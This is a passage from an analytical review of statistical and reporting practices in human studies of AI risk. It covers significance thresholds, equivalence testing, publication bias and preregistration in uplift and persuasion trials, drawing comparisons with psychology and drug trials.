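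Some extensions have been less successful. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the conversations also worked on theories about two recent crises. But in one of the two experiments, they did not make people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting. A small reduction in belief in other theories was barely significant, and lost significance once the researchers adjusted for who returned for the follow-up.

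The harmful version of the effect has been tested less. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies, three of them preregistered. The third repeated the second with one change, an added instruction for the AI to be truthful. That is close to a direct replication, but the same team ran both studies and treated all its analyses of the third as exploratory.

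*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on trust in bad advice, three of which included a questionnaire on how easily people are persuaded. In all three, people with higher scores were more likely to give way to the AI, and the estimates were of similar size. The result was statistically significant only in the third experiment and in the pooled data. Counting significant results would give one success and two failures, but the data are consistent with the same effect in all three experiments.

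The material on these studies contains no independent direct replication of an experiment on overreliance, emotional dependence or loss of skill. That is weak evidence that none exists, because neither of the two searches was aimed specifically at those subjects. For loss of skill, the larger studies that *PAUSE* lists are not experiments. One surveyed 666 people and found that heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking, which could also happen if people who think less critically use AI more. Another analysed 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This result fits the concern behind the MIT study and comes from far more people, but other changes in the same years could have contributed to the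 decline.

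## Whether missed dangers should count for more than false alarms

Psychology's reforms mostly target false positives, but some, such as strict corrections for multiple comparisons, also make real effects harder to detect. Psychologists can often accept missing an effect, because a later study may find it. But a company that misses a dangerous capability may release the model before anyone runs a second trial. Researchers therefore disagree about whether human studies of AI risk should keep psychology's statistical rules, relax them or drop significance tests.

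### The case for accepting more false alarms

The usual error rates already reflect a judgement that false positives are worse than false negatives. Lakens (2019) quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen's explanation of why 80 per cent power became the common target. Cohen considered false positives about four times as serious as false negatives, so he paired a 5 per cent chance of a false positive with a 20 per cent chance of a false negative. He hoped researchers would ignore this convention whenever their subject gave them a reason to.

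OpenAI offered such a reason when it published its inconclusive GPT-4 trial. The company wanted the trial to work as a "tripwire", a test that signals a need for caution and further testing. It argued that modern statistics mostly guards against false positives, but that a false negative may do much more harm in tests of model risk because it makes the tripwire less reliable. This argument is most convincing when an alarm leads only to another test, because a false alarm then wastes some time and money, while a missed danger may end the investigation.

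Drug regulators already treat harms differently from benefits. The US regulator, the FDA, issued guidance on trial statistics in 1998 that accepts corrections for multiple testing in tests for side effects but says that false negatives are "usually of more concern". Under the guidance, researchers may use p-values to flag differences that deserve a closer look, but should interpret uncorrected significant results with care.

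A strict significance threshold can also favour whoever runs a small study. In *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) ask whether industries should be encouraged to study their environmental impact with designs that could detect only extreme damage. They also reanalyse a study that included only three lakes cleared of introduced fish. Three years after the removal, tadpoles were about two-thirds scarcer there than in naturally fish-free lakes, but the p-value was 0.14 and the original author treated the difference as non-significant.

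*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that studies of harmful uplift should "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science". It recommends 95 per cent power to detect the smallest effect of concern, while keeping the significance threshold (α) at 0.05. It also recommends lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, and reporting both raw and corrected p-values with effect sizes and confidence intervals. Readers could then apply their own correction. They could not do this for total accuracy in OpenAI's trial because the company did not report the p-value for that result.

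The power target sets both error rates at 5 per cent, so it treats misses and false alarms as equally serious. This is more moderate than the word "invert", which suggests that misses are worse. Reaching 95 per cent power in a one-sided test still takes about 75 per cent more participants than reaching 80 per cent.

### How the costs change the best threshold

Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, gives a formula for weighing the two errors:

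expected loss = (cost of a false alarm × probability of no effect × α) + (cost of a miss × probability of a real effect × probability of missing it)

Suppose a company runs a trial with 50 people in each arm and will restrict the model if a one-sided test is significant. The company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the model raises people's scores by 0.4 standard deviations, which would be dangerous, and a 70 per cent chance that it has no effect. A false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 10.

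With α at 0.05, the trial would miss 36 per cent of real effects of this size. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.05 × 1 for false alarms plus 0.3 × 0.36 × 10 for misses, or about 1.12. The table compares this loss with those for other thresholds and for two policies that need no trial.

| Rule | Real effects missed | False alarms when there is no effect | Expected loss if a miss costs 10 | Expected loss if a miss costs 1 |
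|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.001 | 86% | 0.1% | 2.59 | 0.26 |
| α = 0.005 | 72% | 0.5% | 2.16 | 0.22 |
| α = 0.05 | 36% | 5% | 1.12 | 0.14 |
| α = 0.20 | 12% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Restrict every model | 0% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Release every model | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 0.30 |

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, raising the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 cuts the expected loss by more than half. At 0.05, the company would be better off restricting every model without running the trial. A Bonferroni correction for five tests would make things worse by lowering the threshold to 0.01, at which the trial would miss 63 per cent of real effects.

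If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a threshold of 0.05 is better than 0.20. The 0.20 threshold becomes better once a miss is about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The result also depends on how likely a dangerous effect was beforehand. If the chance were below about 6 per cent instead of 30, 0.05 would be better even if a miss were ten times as bad, because nearly all the extra alarms at 0.20 would be false.

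Nobody knows precisely how serious each error would be, or the probabilities involved. Aisbett warns that a threshold that is close to ideal under one set of assumptions can perform badly under another. Mudge and colleagues would treat the two errors as equally serious unless there is a strong justification not to. The possibility of a catastrophe is a strong justification, but it doesn't determine how much more a missed danger should count than a false alarm, and counting it twice as much leads to a different threshold from counting it 100 times as much.

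More participants reduce the expected loss however the two errors are weighted. With about 136 people per arm, the trial would have 95 per cent power at α = 0.05, and the expected loss when misses count for more than false alarms would fall to about 0.19. With 50 people per arm, that loss is at least 0.40 at any threshold. These figures leave out the cost of running the trial, which is the main reason companies run small ones.

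Very large studies may need a stricter threshold. *Justify Your Alpha* points out that when power is very high, a p-value just below 0.05 can be more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. If a persuasion experiment has 99.9 per cent power to detect the effect its planners care about, a one-sided p-value of 0.04 is nearly 19 times as likely under no effect as under an effect of that size. Requiring a lenient threshold in every AI risk study would therefore be as arbitrary as the rule it replaced.

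### What a lenient threshold does not fix

A lenient threshold lets smaller estimates reach significance, which reduces exaggeration but does not remove it. If the true effect in the example were 0.2 standard deviations, significant estimates would average about 2.2 times the true effect at α = 0.05 and 1.7 times at α = 0.20. A company that used those estimates to set the strength of its safeguards would still overreact.

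Analytic flexibility produces more false alarms when the significance threshold is lenient. If researchers can choose among five unrelated outcomes, a useless model will produce at least one significant result 23 per cent of the time at α = 0.05 and 67 per cent of the time at α = 0.20. Publishing raw and corrected p-values together makes the choice visible, but a company can still emphasise whichever one suits it, so it has to say before the trial which one will determine its decision.

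False alarms also do harm. They can keep a useful model from people doing legitimate research, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously if too many are false. In the example, about 15 per cent of alarms would be false at α = 0.05 and 35 per cent at α = 0.20.

An easily triggered alarm may be of little use to a company, as Amazon's trial shows. Besides a strict rule for material uplift, Gupta and colleagues used an easier criterion that required experts to rate only 10 per cent of the model's sampled instruction as expert-level. The model met this criterion in all four fields, with ratings of between 19 and 69 per cent, but met the strict rule in only one. The easier criterion involved no comparison with a control arm, so it could not show what the model added. Meeting it was a reason to keep testing but gave little guidance on where to put safeguards.

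*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes the opposite position from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. It recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. It allows a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. It also tells researchers to base their sample size on the strict threshold. In the example, 95 per cent power at 0.005 would require about 223 people per arm, which is four times the total size of the median uplift study in the interviews described earlier.

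The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can take a precaution on weaker evidence than a scientific claim requires. Aisbett proposes testing the same hypothesis at several thresholds and tying each to a different decision. In Aisbett's example, researchers comparing diets for overweight dogs would approach local vets if the result were significant at 0.05, recommend the diet more widely at 0.01, and have the sponsor manufacture it at 0.001.

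An AI company could decide in advance that a result significant at the 0.20 level will lead to a larger trial, one at 0.05 to temporary safeguards, and one at 0.005 to a public claim that the model provides uplift. The company could then act on weak signs of danger without presenting every one as a finding. This would work only if the company had the money and time for the larger trial and held back the model until the trial ended.

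### Describing instead of testing

Romero-Severson and colleagues object to choosing a threshold at all. After their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, they concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They also think regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. They say researchers should record what goes wrong at each stage and watch how people use the AI system, and that these observations are at least as important as the success rate.

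Their best evidence comes from early sessions in which an AI system told volunteers to press red buttons on equipment that had none. By watching the volunteers, the team learned where the AI's help went wrong, whereas completion rates alone would have shown only that some people failed. This suggested a possible safeguard in which models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. A study too small to estimate an effect can still reveal a problem like this.

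Knowledge of how a model helps or fails can also go out of date, as when the red-button problem seemed to disappear after the team switched to ChatGPT o1. And some users of these studies have to make decisions, as Amazon and Anthropic did when choosing safeguards for their models. If a company has only a description, someone has to judge whether it is alarming enough to act on, and outsiders cannot check that judgement unless a rule was fixed in advance.

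Readers can also see what they expect in a description. The team calls its results "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but they are also consistent with no uplift. A worried reader may focus on the finding that more novices with the AI system succeeded at the first attempt, and a sceptic on the imaginary buttons.

Differences between people are a reason to randomise more of them, and Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better. As a rule of thumb, they suggest about 100 people in the AI arm to detect uplift that occurs 1 per cent of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such case. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 300 people. One success would also not show that the AI system was responsible, since someone in the control arm might have succeeded too.

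The FDA's guidance offers some support for description. It says that descriptive statistics with confidence intervals are the best way to present safety data in most drug trials, mainly because a drug can have a huge range of side effects, many of them impossible to foresee. This reason applies less to an uplift study, which usually tests one effect that the researchers have predicted.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using interviews, chat logs and screen recordings to explain the numerical results and suggest hypotheses for later trials. It also recommends listing, before collecting data, the ways AI assistance might fail and how to recognise each one. At Los Alamos, that could have meant deciding beforehand which kinds of mistake would count as reassuring.

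### Ruling out a dangerous effect

A conventional test starts from the assumption that the model has no effect and checks whether the data contradict it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the common version, which uses two one-sided tests, one against an upper limit and one against a lower limit. Researchers base both limits on the smallest effect they care about.

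A safety study needs only the upper test. That test's significance threshold limits the chance of clearing a dangerous model, so a strict threshold now protects the public instead of the company. In the example, the company would clear the model only if the AI arm's lead was less than about 0.07 standard deviations. It would clear a model with no effect 64 per cent of the time, and one with an effect of 0.4 only 5 per cent of the time. If the company restricted every model it could not clear, its expected loss with misses weighted more heavily than false alarms would be about 0.40, very close to the lowest possible for a trial of that size.

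This test also removes the advantage of running a small study. With ten people per arm, the company could clear the model only if people with the AI system did at least a third of a standard deviation worse than people in the control arm.

Bayesian reporting answers the same question by giving the probability that the effect is larger than a chosen limit, given the data and the researchers' starting beliefs. Suppose the AI arm in the example leads by 0.1 standard deviations. If the researchers start by treating all effect sizes as equally likely, the true effect has about a 7 per cent chance of being above 0.4 and a 31 per cent chance of being above 0.2.

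If missing a danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should restrict the model when that probability is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The probability depends on starting beliefs, especially in a small trial. After seeing the same data, someone who expected an effect near zero might put the chance of it exceeding 0.4 below 1 per cent, while someone who expected an effect of about 0.4 might put it at 14 per cent and restrict the model. Reporting the result under several starting beliefs would show whether the decision depends on them.

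Both methods require a threshold for how large a benefit counts as dangerous. For example, the Active Site trial reported an 85.5 per cent probability that AI provided some benefit, but a safety decision depends on the probability that the benefit is large enough to be dangerous.

### Choosing the smallest effect of concern

In medicine, patients can help set the limit. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, which patients rate by marking a 100-millimetre line. They say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same when their rating changes by 9 millimetres, so researchers can treat smaller changes as unimportant.

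There is no similar way to ask how much uplift is dangerous. OpenAI said it did not know, and Amazon used 10 per cent of each measure's scale. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives the example of a fivefold increase in performance, but the largest ratio in its own table of earlier studies is 2.5. That ratio came from the Opus 4 trial, so an increase half as large as the example had already influenced a company's safeguards.

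The size of increase that counts as dangerous can determine both how many people a trial needs and what it concludes. If 10 per cent of the control arm succeeds, a trial needs about 26 people per arm for 95 per cent power to detect a fivefold increase, but about 273 to detect a doubling. The Active Site trial's 95 per cent confidence intervals for completing the core laboratory tasks exclude both a fivefold increase and a rise of 10 percentage points. By either standard, the trial ruled out a dangerous effect for the novices and models it tested, but it did not rule out a doubling.

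Ratios are also unreliable when few people in the control arm succeed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* would treat an infinite ratio as a reason for the highest level of scrutiny, since it means people can do something with the AI system that they could never do without it. But if one novice in five can succeed unaided, a control arm of five people will have no successes about a third of the time. One success in the AI arm would then make the ratio infinite by chance. Conversely, if more than a fifth of the control arm succeeds, a fivefold increase in the success rate is impossible.

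A limit based on expected harm would avoid some of these problems, since it could account for how many people might attempt an attack and how much damage one success would do, though both numbers are very uncertain. Gupta and colleagues moved partway towards this with a secondary criterion, basing its limits on how often known attempts at real attacks had succeeded. Few such attempts are on record, and they may not show what people with better tools could do.

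Aisbett cites the statistician Sander Greenland's suggestion that people other than the researchers may be better placed to judge the consequences of errors. For AI risk, these people could include regulators and biosecurity specialists with no stake in the model's release. A company has an interest in setting a high limit for its own product, and if it chooses the limit after seeing the data, it can place it just above the confidence interval.

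## How much is published and how much is registered in advance

A company that runs its own trial decides whether anyone else sees the result. If that decision depends on what the trial found, the published record will be misleading even when every study in it is sound. The clearest measurements of this problem come from medicine, because drug companies have to show their trials to a regulator.

### What happened to the antidepressant trials

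Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) explains that his worst case was a field whose journals contained only the 5 per cent of studies that were false positives. Suppose 20 teams test a useless tool and one gets a significant result by chance. If only that team publishes, readers see one positive study, with nothing in the paper to make them suspicious.

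To measure publication bias, researchers need a list of every study, including the unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list for new drugs, because companies seeking approval must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that seemed to report a positive outcome, and only three were published as negative or questionable.

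The journals had published 51 trials, of which 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51 per cent of trials were positive. The published effects were 32 per cent larger overall than the effects in the full data, and 69 per cent larger for one drug. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held manuscripts back or journals had rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By then, medicine had introduced requirements to register trials (2005) and, in the US, to report their results (2007). The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from about a tenth to 47 per cent (7 of 15). The gap between the published effect and the effect in the FDA's data had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. Registration may not explain all of the improvement, because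 the newer trials were also about three times as large. The 47 per cent is also imprecise because it is based on only 15 trials, and its confidence interval runs from about 25 to 70 per cent.

For vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, Turner and colleagues list a public registry number and a journal article for both positive trials, but neither for any of the five negative ones. The negative trials may have been run too early for the registration rules to apply. Still, without the FDA's files, outsiders might never have learned that five of the seven trials were negative.

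### What is missing from the AI record

No regulator appears to hold a comparable file of human uplift studies. The nearest substitute is the set of 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people who ran them. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the interviewees expected the other three to stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons.

Three in 16 is about 19 per cent, compared with 31 per cent of the older antidepressant trials. The true share of uplift studies that are unpublished is probably higher, because Paskov and colleagues began their search with published studies and only one company employee agreed to talk. They suspect that other company staff did not take part because of limits on what they could disclose.

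In a field this small, three unpublished studies can substantially change the share that found uplift. Suppose four of the nine published studies had found it (44 per cent). Including the three unpublished studies would raise the share to 58 per cent if all of them had found uplift, or lower it to 33 per cent if none had.

Companies often describe their trials only in a model report, the document that accompanies a new model. One interviewee said it is "very difficult to know what was actually done" from these reports, including whether participants had a day or a week. Another pointed out that outside researchers can write the right to publish into their contracts, though Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on the researchers' bargaining power.

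*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, was an attempt to improve these reports. Its formal criteria cover benchmarks, but human uplift studies get only provisional advice in an appendix. The appendix recommends that developers report how they designed the task and recruited participants, how they kept the control arm away from AI, and which models and training the AI arm received. It also recommends that they make clear what a small study has the power to show. On other points, it refers them to guidance from other fields, such as public trial registries and CONSORT, medicine's checklist for reporting randomised trials.

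Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used the STREAM standard to assess the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight, at least one partly met another eight, and none met the remaining seven. Individual tests did worse than these pooled results suggest. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even partly, and no test in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23. All three reports predate STREAM, so the scores show what companies did without it. Reed and colleagues also chose reports with unusually full documentation, so the typical report of the time was probably less informative.

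One of the seven unmet criteria, which is close to preregistration, requires a company to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion about a model's risk and whether it registered that in advance. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had indicative thresholds for internal use, but neither report set out which combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues left human uplift studies out of the audit, so it provides no evidence on whether companies follow the appendix.

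### Which way the bias runs

Antidepressant makers gained by showing that their drugs had an effect. An AI company testing whether its model can be misused is more like a drug company looking for side effects, since it usually gains if the trial finds nothing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. If AI companies did the same, the unpublished trials would be the alarming ones, so the published record would understate the danger.

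Other incentives favor alarming results. Journals and reporters tend to find null results dull, and an alarming result may bring AI risk researchers more attention and funding. Some companies may also benefit from a reputation for building powerful models. These motives are plausible but undocumented, and both kinds of result have been published. Anthropic, for example, has reported both its eight-person laboratory pilot, which found no evidence of uplift, and the 2.53-fold ratio for Opus 4.

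Security concerns can hold back positive findings even if everyone involved is honest. If a detailed report shows that a model helped novices, an attacker could learn from it which model to use and for which step. An attacker would learn much less from a report that the model did not help. Sometimes these concerns only delay publication. For example, Gupta and colleagues published Amazon's radiological finding only after the company had changed the model and retested it.

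It is therefore unclear whether the published studies overstate or understate the effect of AI. A sceptical reader could reasonably lower every published effect in the antidepressant trials, but doing the same to uplift studies would make the estimates less accurate if the missing results were mostly alarming.

### Why the usual statistical checks fail

The best-known method for inferring missing studies from published ones is the funnel plot, which charts each study's estimate against its precision. Large studies should cluster around the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If researchers have left small, disappointing studies unpublished, one side of the wide end looks empty.

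Funnel plots can miss reporting bias even when it is known to exist. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes funnel plots of the published trials that Turner and colleagues had traced. None of the 12 plots seemed to show larger benefits in smaller trials, although 60 per cent of the sertraline trials and 67 per cent of the bupropion trials had unpublished results. The journals contained only about four trials per drug on average, too few to form a recognisable shape.

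Having a dozen uplift studies would not help much. With 12 studies, the correlation between effect size and standard error has to be at least about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and a test has 80 per cent power only if the true correlation is at least about 0.73. A bias strong enough to distort the average could easily produce a weaker correlation.

The studies also differ too much from one another for a funnel plot, which assumes that they all estimate roughly the same effect and that small studies differ from large ones mainly by chance. In research on AI risk, laboratory trials are small because they are expensive, while persuasion experiments are cheap enough to be large. If chatbots are better at changing opinions than at teaching laboratory skills, the plot will be lopsided even if no studies are missing. The plot may also look symmetrical when many studies are missing, if some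 teams withhold dull results and others withhold alarming ones.

Another method, the p-curve, uses only significant results. If an effect is real, very low p-values should be more common than values just under 0.05. The method needs a reasonable number of significant results, but the main comparisons in the OpenAI, RAND and Active Site trials were all non-significant. A public list of trials, made before anyone knows the results, would reveal more than any of these methods.

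### How often psychologists use the remedies

Psychology has had preregistration and registered reports for more than a decade, but most of its papers still use neither. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, examined 400 empirical articles from 2022, 200 drawn at random from all psychology journals and 200 from prominent ones. *Open science practices in five leading journals in the organizational sciences* reports that Hardwicke and colleagues found that 7 per cent of articles were preregistered and 14 per cent had public data. It dates the work to 2022, the year an earlier audit by Hardwicke and colleagues came out, but the figures are too high for that audit and almost certainly describe the newer sample.

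The earlier audit covered 250 articles published between 2014 and 2017. *The transparency of quantitative empirical legal research* reports that 3 per cent were preregistered and about 2 per cent had available data. Both practices have therefore become more common, from a very low base. In a conference abstract, Hardwicke calls the increase between 2017 and 2022 modest and says that psychologists still widely neglect transparency. A more recent count by Schulz-Hardt covers empirical articles by psychologists at universities in Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The share that linked to a preregistration rose from 5 per cent in 2020 to 12 per cent in 2023.

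Surveys show higher rates than audits do. *Open science practices in five leading journals in the organizational sciences* cites a survey in which about half the psychologists said they had preregistered hypotheses, and a similar share said they had made data or code public. The survey and the audits can both be right, because someone who has preregistered only one study out of twenty would still answer yes.

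Registered reports are much rarer. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* describes a search of the titles and abstracts of nearly 59,000 articles in 12 journals. The search found 82 registered reports or similar articles (0.14 per cent), 40 of them in one journal, *PLoS One*. The figure is rough because the search could not separate registered reports from other registered studies and missed papers that mentioned registration only in the main text. Replications made up 25 of the 82 articles but only 3.4 per cent of all the articles, so researchers used the format disproportionately to check old findings.

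### People and AI

Collins's impression, published in June 2025, is that preregistration is rare in human-computer interaction and that fewer than a tenth of the field's papers have open data. It is not based on a random sample, and nobody else checked the classification.

Collins also emailed many authors to ask for data and materials. About a fifth replied within a day and sent them, and most of the rest did not reply. Those who shared typically worked in economics, management or business schools, while computer scientists rarely answered. Conference rules may be part of the reason, since the main conferences Collins checked encourage authors to share materials but do not require it.

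The audits suggest that Collins is too generous to psychology in saying, in the same post, that preregistration and open data are "becoming common, if not required" there. If only 14 per cent of psychology articles had public data in 2022, human-computer interaction would not be far behind at just under 10 per cent. The two fields may differ more in how easily others can repeat the work. Collins expects no replication crisis in human-computer interaction, because many experiments depend on custom-built models and interfaces that outsiders cannot afford to rebuild. Weak results would drop out of use without anyone publicly refuting them.

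Related studies measure how well people do on benchmarks so that AI models can be compared with them. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 of these baselines with a reporting checklist and concludes that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model is "super-human". A model will look more dangerous than it is if the human participants were unmotivated or badly chosen, and safer than it is if they had more time or better tools than readers realise.

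### Registration in the main studies of AI risk

The table shows what several of the larger or better-known studies registered in advance. One of them, *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), tested whether people can recognise synthetic video. Its first study recruited 360 Americans and dropped 27 under preregistered quality criteria.

| Study | Sample | Public registration and analysis plan | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
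| Hong and colleagues (laboratory skills) | 153 | Two registrations on AsPredicted; analysis plan public | One laboratory |
| Gupta and colleagues (attack planning) | 527 | Registration not stated; criteria described as pre-specified | Not stated |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (political persuasion) | 76,977 | All three experiments, but not every analysis | Online |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (AI against human persuaders) | 6,923 | All four experiments | Online |
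| Velez and colleagues (persuasion over eight weeks) | 3,160 | Registered | Online |
| *Is Seeing Believing?* (synthetic video) | 333 in the first of three studies | All three studies on the Open Science Framework, with analysis plans | Online |
| Becker and colleagues (software development) | 16 | None mentioned in the methods section | The developers' own projects |
| Kosmyna and colleagues (essay writing) | 54 | None mentioned in the abstract or on the project page | One laboratory |

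All the persuasion experiments in the table were preregistered, a far higher rate than in psychology as a whole. But these are prominent studies, and the rate would probably be lower in a random sample of persuasion research. Preregistration is less consistent among the misuse trials, since neither Gupta and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues mention a public registration.

Apart from registration, the studies also differ in how much data and code they share. Active Site's code is public, and OpenAI released the data from its GPT-4 trial. RAND published the scores of its teams' plans. Gupta and colleagues do not mention releasing data or code, so outsiders cannot reanalyse Amazon's trial.

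The Active Site and Los Alamos laboratory trials each took place in one location. An online experiment can reach people across a country, but one team still writes the materials and runs the analysis. Velez and colleagues tested much the same kind of conversation as Hackenburg and colleagues did, but used their own design, so the two experiments are not a multi-site study.

None of the studies in the table appears to have been a registered report. Even Active Site used AsPredicted, which only stores and time-stamps plans.

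*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a scale for open research practices. At the lowest level, researchers disclose which practices they followed. At the second, they deposit the plans, data and code where others can use them. At the third, an independent party such as a journal or auditor confirms that the material is complete and that the registration came before the data. The fourth involves repeating the analysis or the study. Active Site comes close to the second level. Amazon's trial does not fully reach the first, because readers learn that the criteria were set in advance but not how or where.

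### Registering a study that has to stay secret

Companies can reasonably object that a public plan for a misuse trial might help attackers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that the UK AI Security Institute host a secure registration service that would store plans under restricted access and arrange an independent review of the methods before a trial began. This would give a sensitive study much of the scrutiny that a registered report receives.

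*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, mentions a simpler device, the cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. Changing even one word of the document produces a different code. A company could publish the hash of its plan before a trial and show the plan to an auditor afterwards. If that plan's hash matches the published one, the company has not altered the plan.

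A hash does not prove that there was only one plan. A company could publish hashes of five different plans and later reveal the one that suited its results, unless it also had to declare how many trials it was running. A hash also does not oblige anyone to report what a trial found. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes, preregistration gives only weak protection against selective reporting if the outcomes stay undisclosed. The template in *Evaluation Cards* therefore has developers state whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and how they deal with the risk of unreported evaluations. A public list giving only each trial's title, start date and sponsor would let outsiders count the unpublished trials, and it would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

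## What preregistration, registered reports and multi-site studies achieve

Psychology's reforms aim to make published results more reliable, whereas a public list of trials would only show how many results are missing. Almost all the evidence that the reforms work comes from psychology and medicine, and much of it is weaker than their popularity suggests.

### Preregistration

Preregistration lets readers compare a study's original plan with the finished paper. If a team measures ten outcomes but names one as the main outcome in advance and sticks to it, the test of that outcome keeps its 5 per cent false positive rate.

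*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded to test drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8 per cent) did. None of the earlier teams had registered their trial before publishing, and all the later ones had.

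Registration required the later teams to name their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If they had been able to present that as the main finding, the success rate might have looked much the same as before 2000. Seven of the 30 earlier papers had not specified a main outcome.

Registration began for every trial at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop in positive results. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival instead of a placebo. Unpublished trials were rare. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would tend to favour positive results. A shortage of good new drugs is harder to dismiss, because approvals of heart drugs had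 been falling since about 1998.

The trials' main outcomes had also changed. By a rough count of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier ones used a bodily measurement, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, as the main outcome. Only four of the later ones did. Treatments can usually change such measurements more easily than they can prevent heart attacks or deaths. But even among the trials that counted heart attacks, deaths and similar events, the success rate fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Registration therefore remains a plausible cause of much of the decline.

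In psychology, preregistered studies do not show a similar drop in positive results. Researchers matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, and the share of positive results was almost identical (69 and 68 per cent). These shares are not strictly comparable, because the researchers counted only preregistered hypotheses in one group and nearly every reported test in the other, but a change as large as the one in heart trials should still have been visible. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 people, compared with 116) and more often included a power calculation (55 per cent, compared with 23 per cent).

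Preregistration may make little difference if researchers do not follow their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first articles to earn a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science*. Of the articles' 38 plans, the team set aside four because it could not identify or find the final plan, and seven because basic details were missing. Six of those seven did not describe the statistical analysis.

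Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the article did not fully disclose. Most often these were changes to the statistical analysis (13 studies) or to the exclusion of participants (12 studies), which are among the easiest ways to turn a non-significant result into a significant one.

Some deviations may be typing errors or sensible responses to unforeseen problems rather than signs of manipulation. These researchers were also the journal's earliest users of a new practice. Later work is only a little more encouraging. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* reports that four manuscripts, or 28 per cent, either followed their plan or disclosed every change. That implies a sample of about 14, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 55 per cent.

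A vague plan offers little protection even if the researchers follow it. "We will test whether GPT-4 improves performance" would have fit any of the 50 comparisons in OpenAI's trial. A useful plan for a human uplift study names one main outcome and its pass mark. It must also specify what the team will do if the provider updates or withdraws the model, if a stronger model comes out, or if control participants turn out to have used AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to record deviations as they happen and to report both the original and the revised analysis if they have to change a measure partway through.

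### A retracted claim that the reforms work

A 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to provide direct evidence for the reforms. The team reported that four laboratories discovered 16 new effects using large samples, preregistered tests and openly shared methods, then tried to replicate one another's findings. They succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time in earlier replication projects, and credited the reforms for the higher rate.

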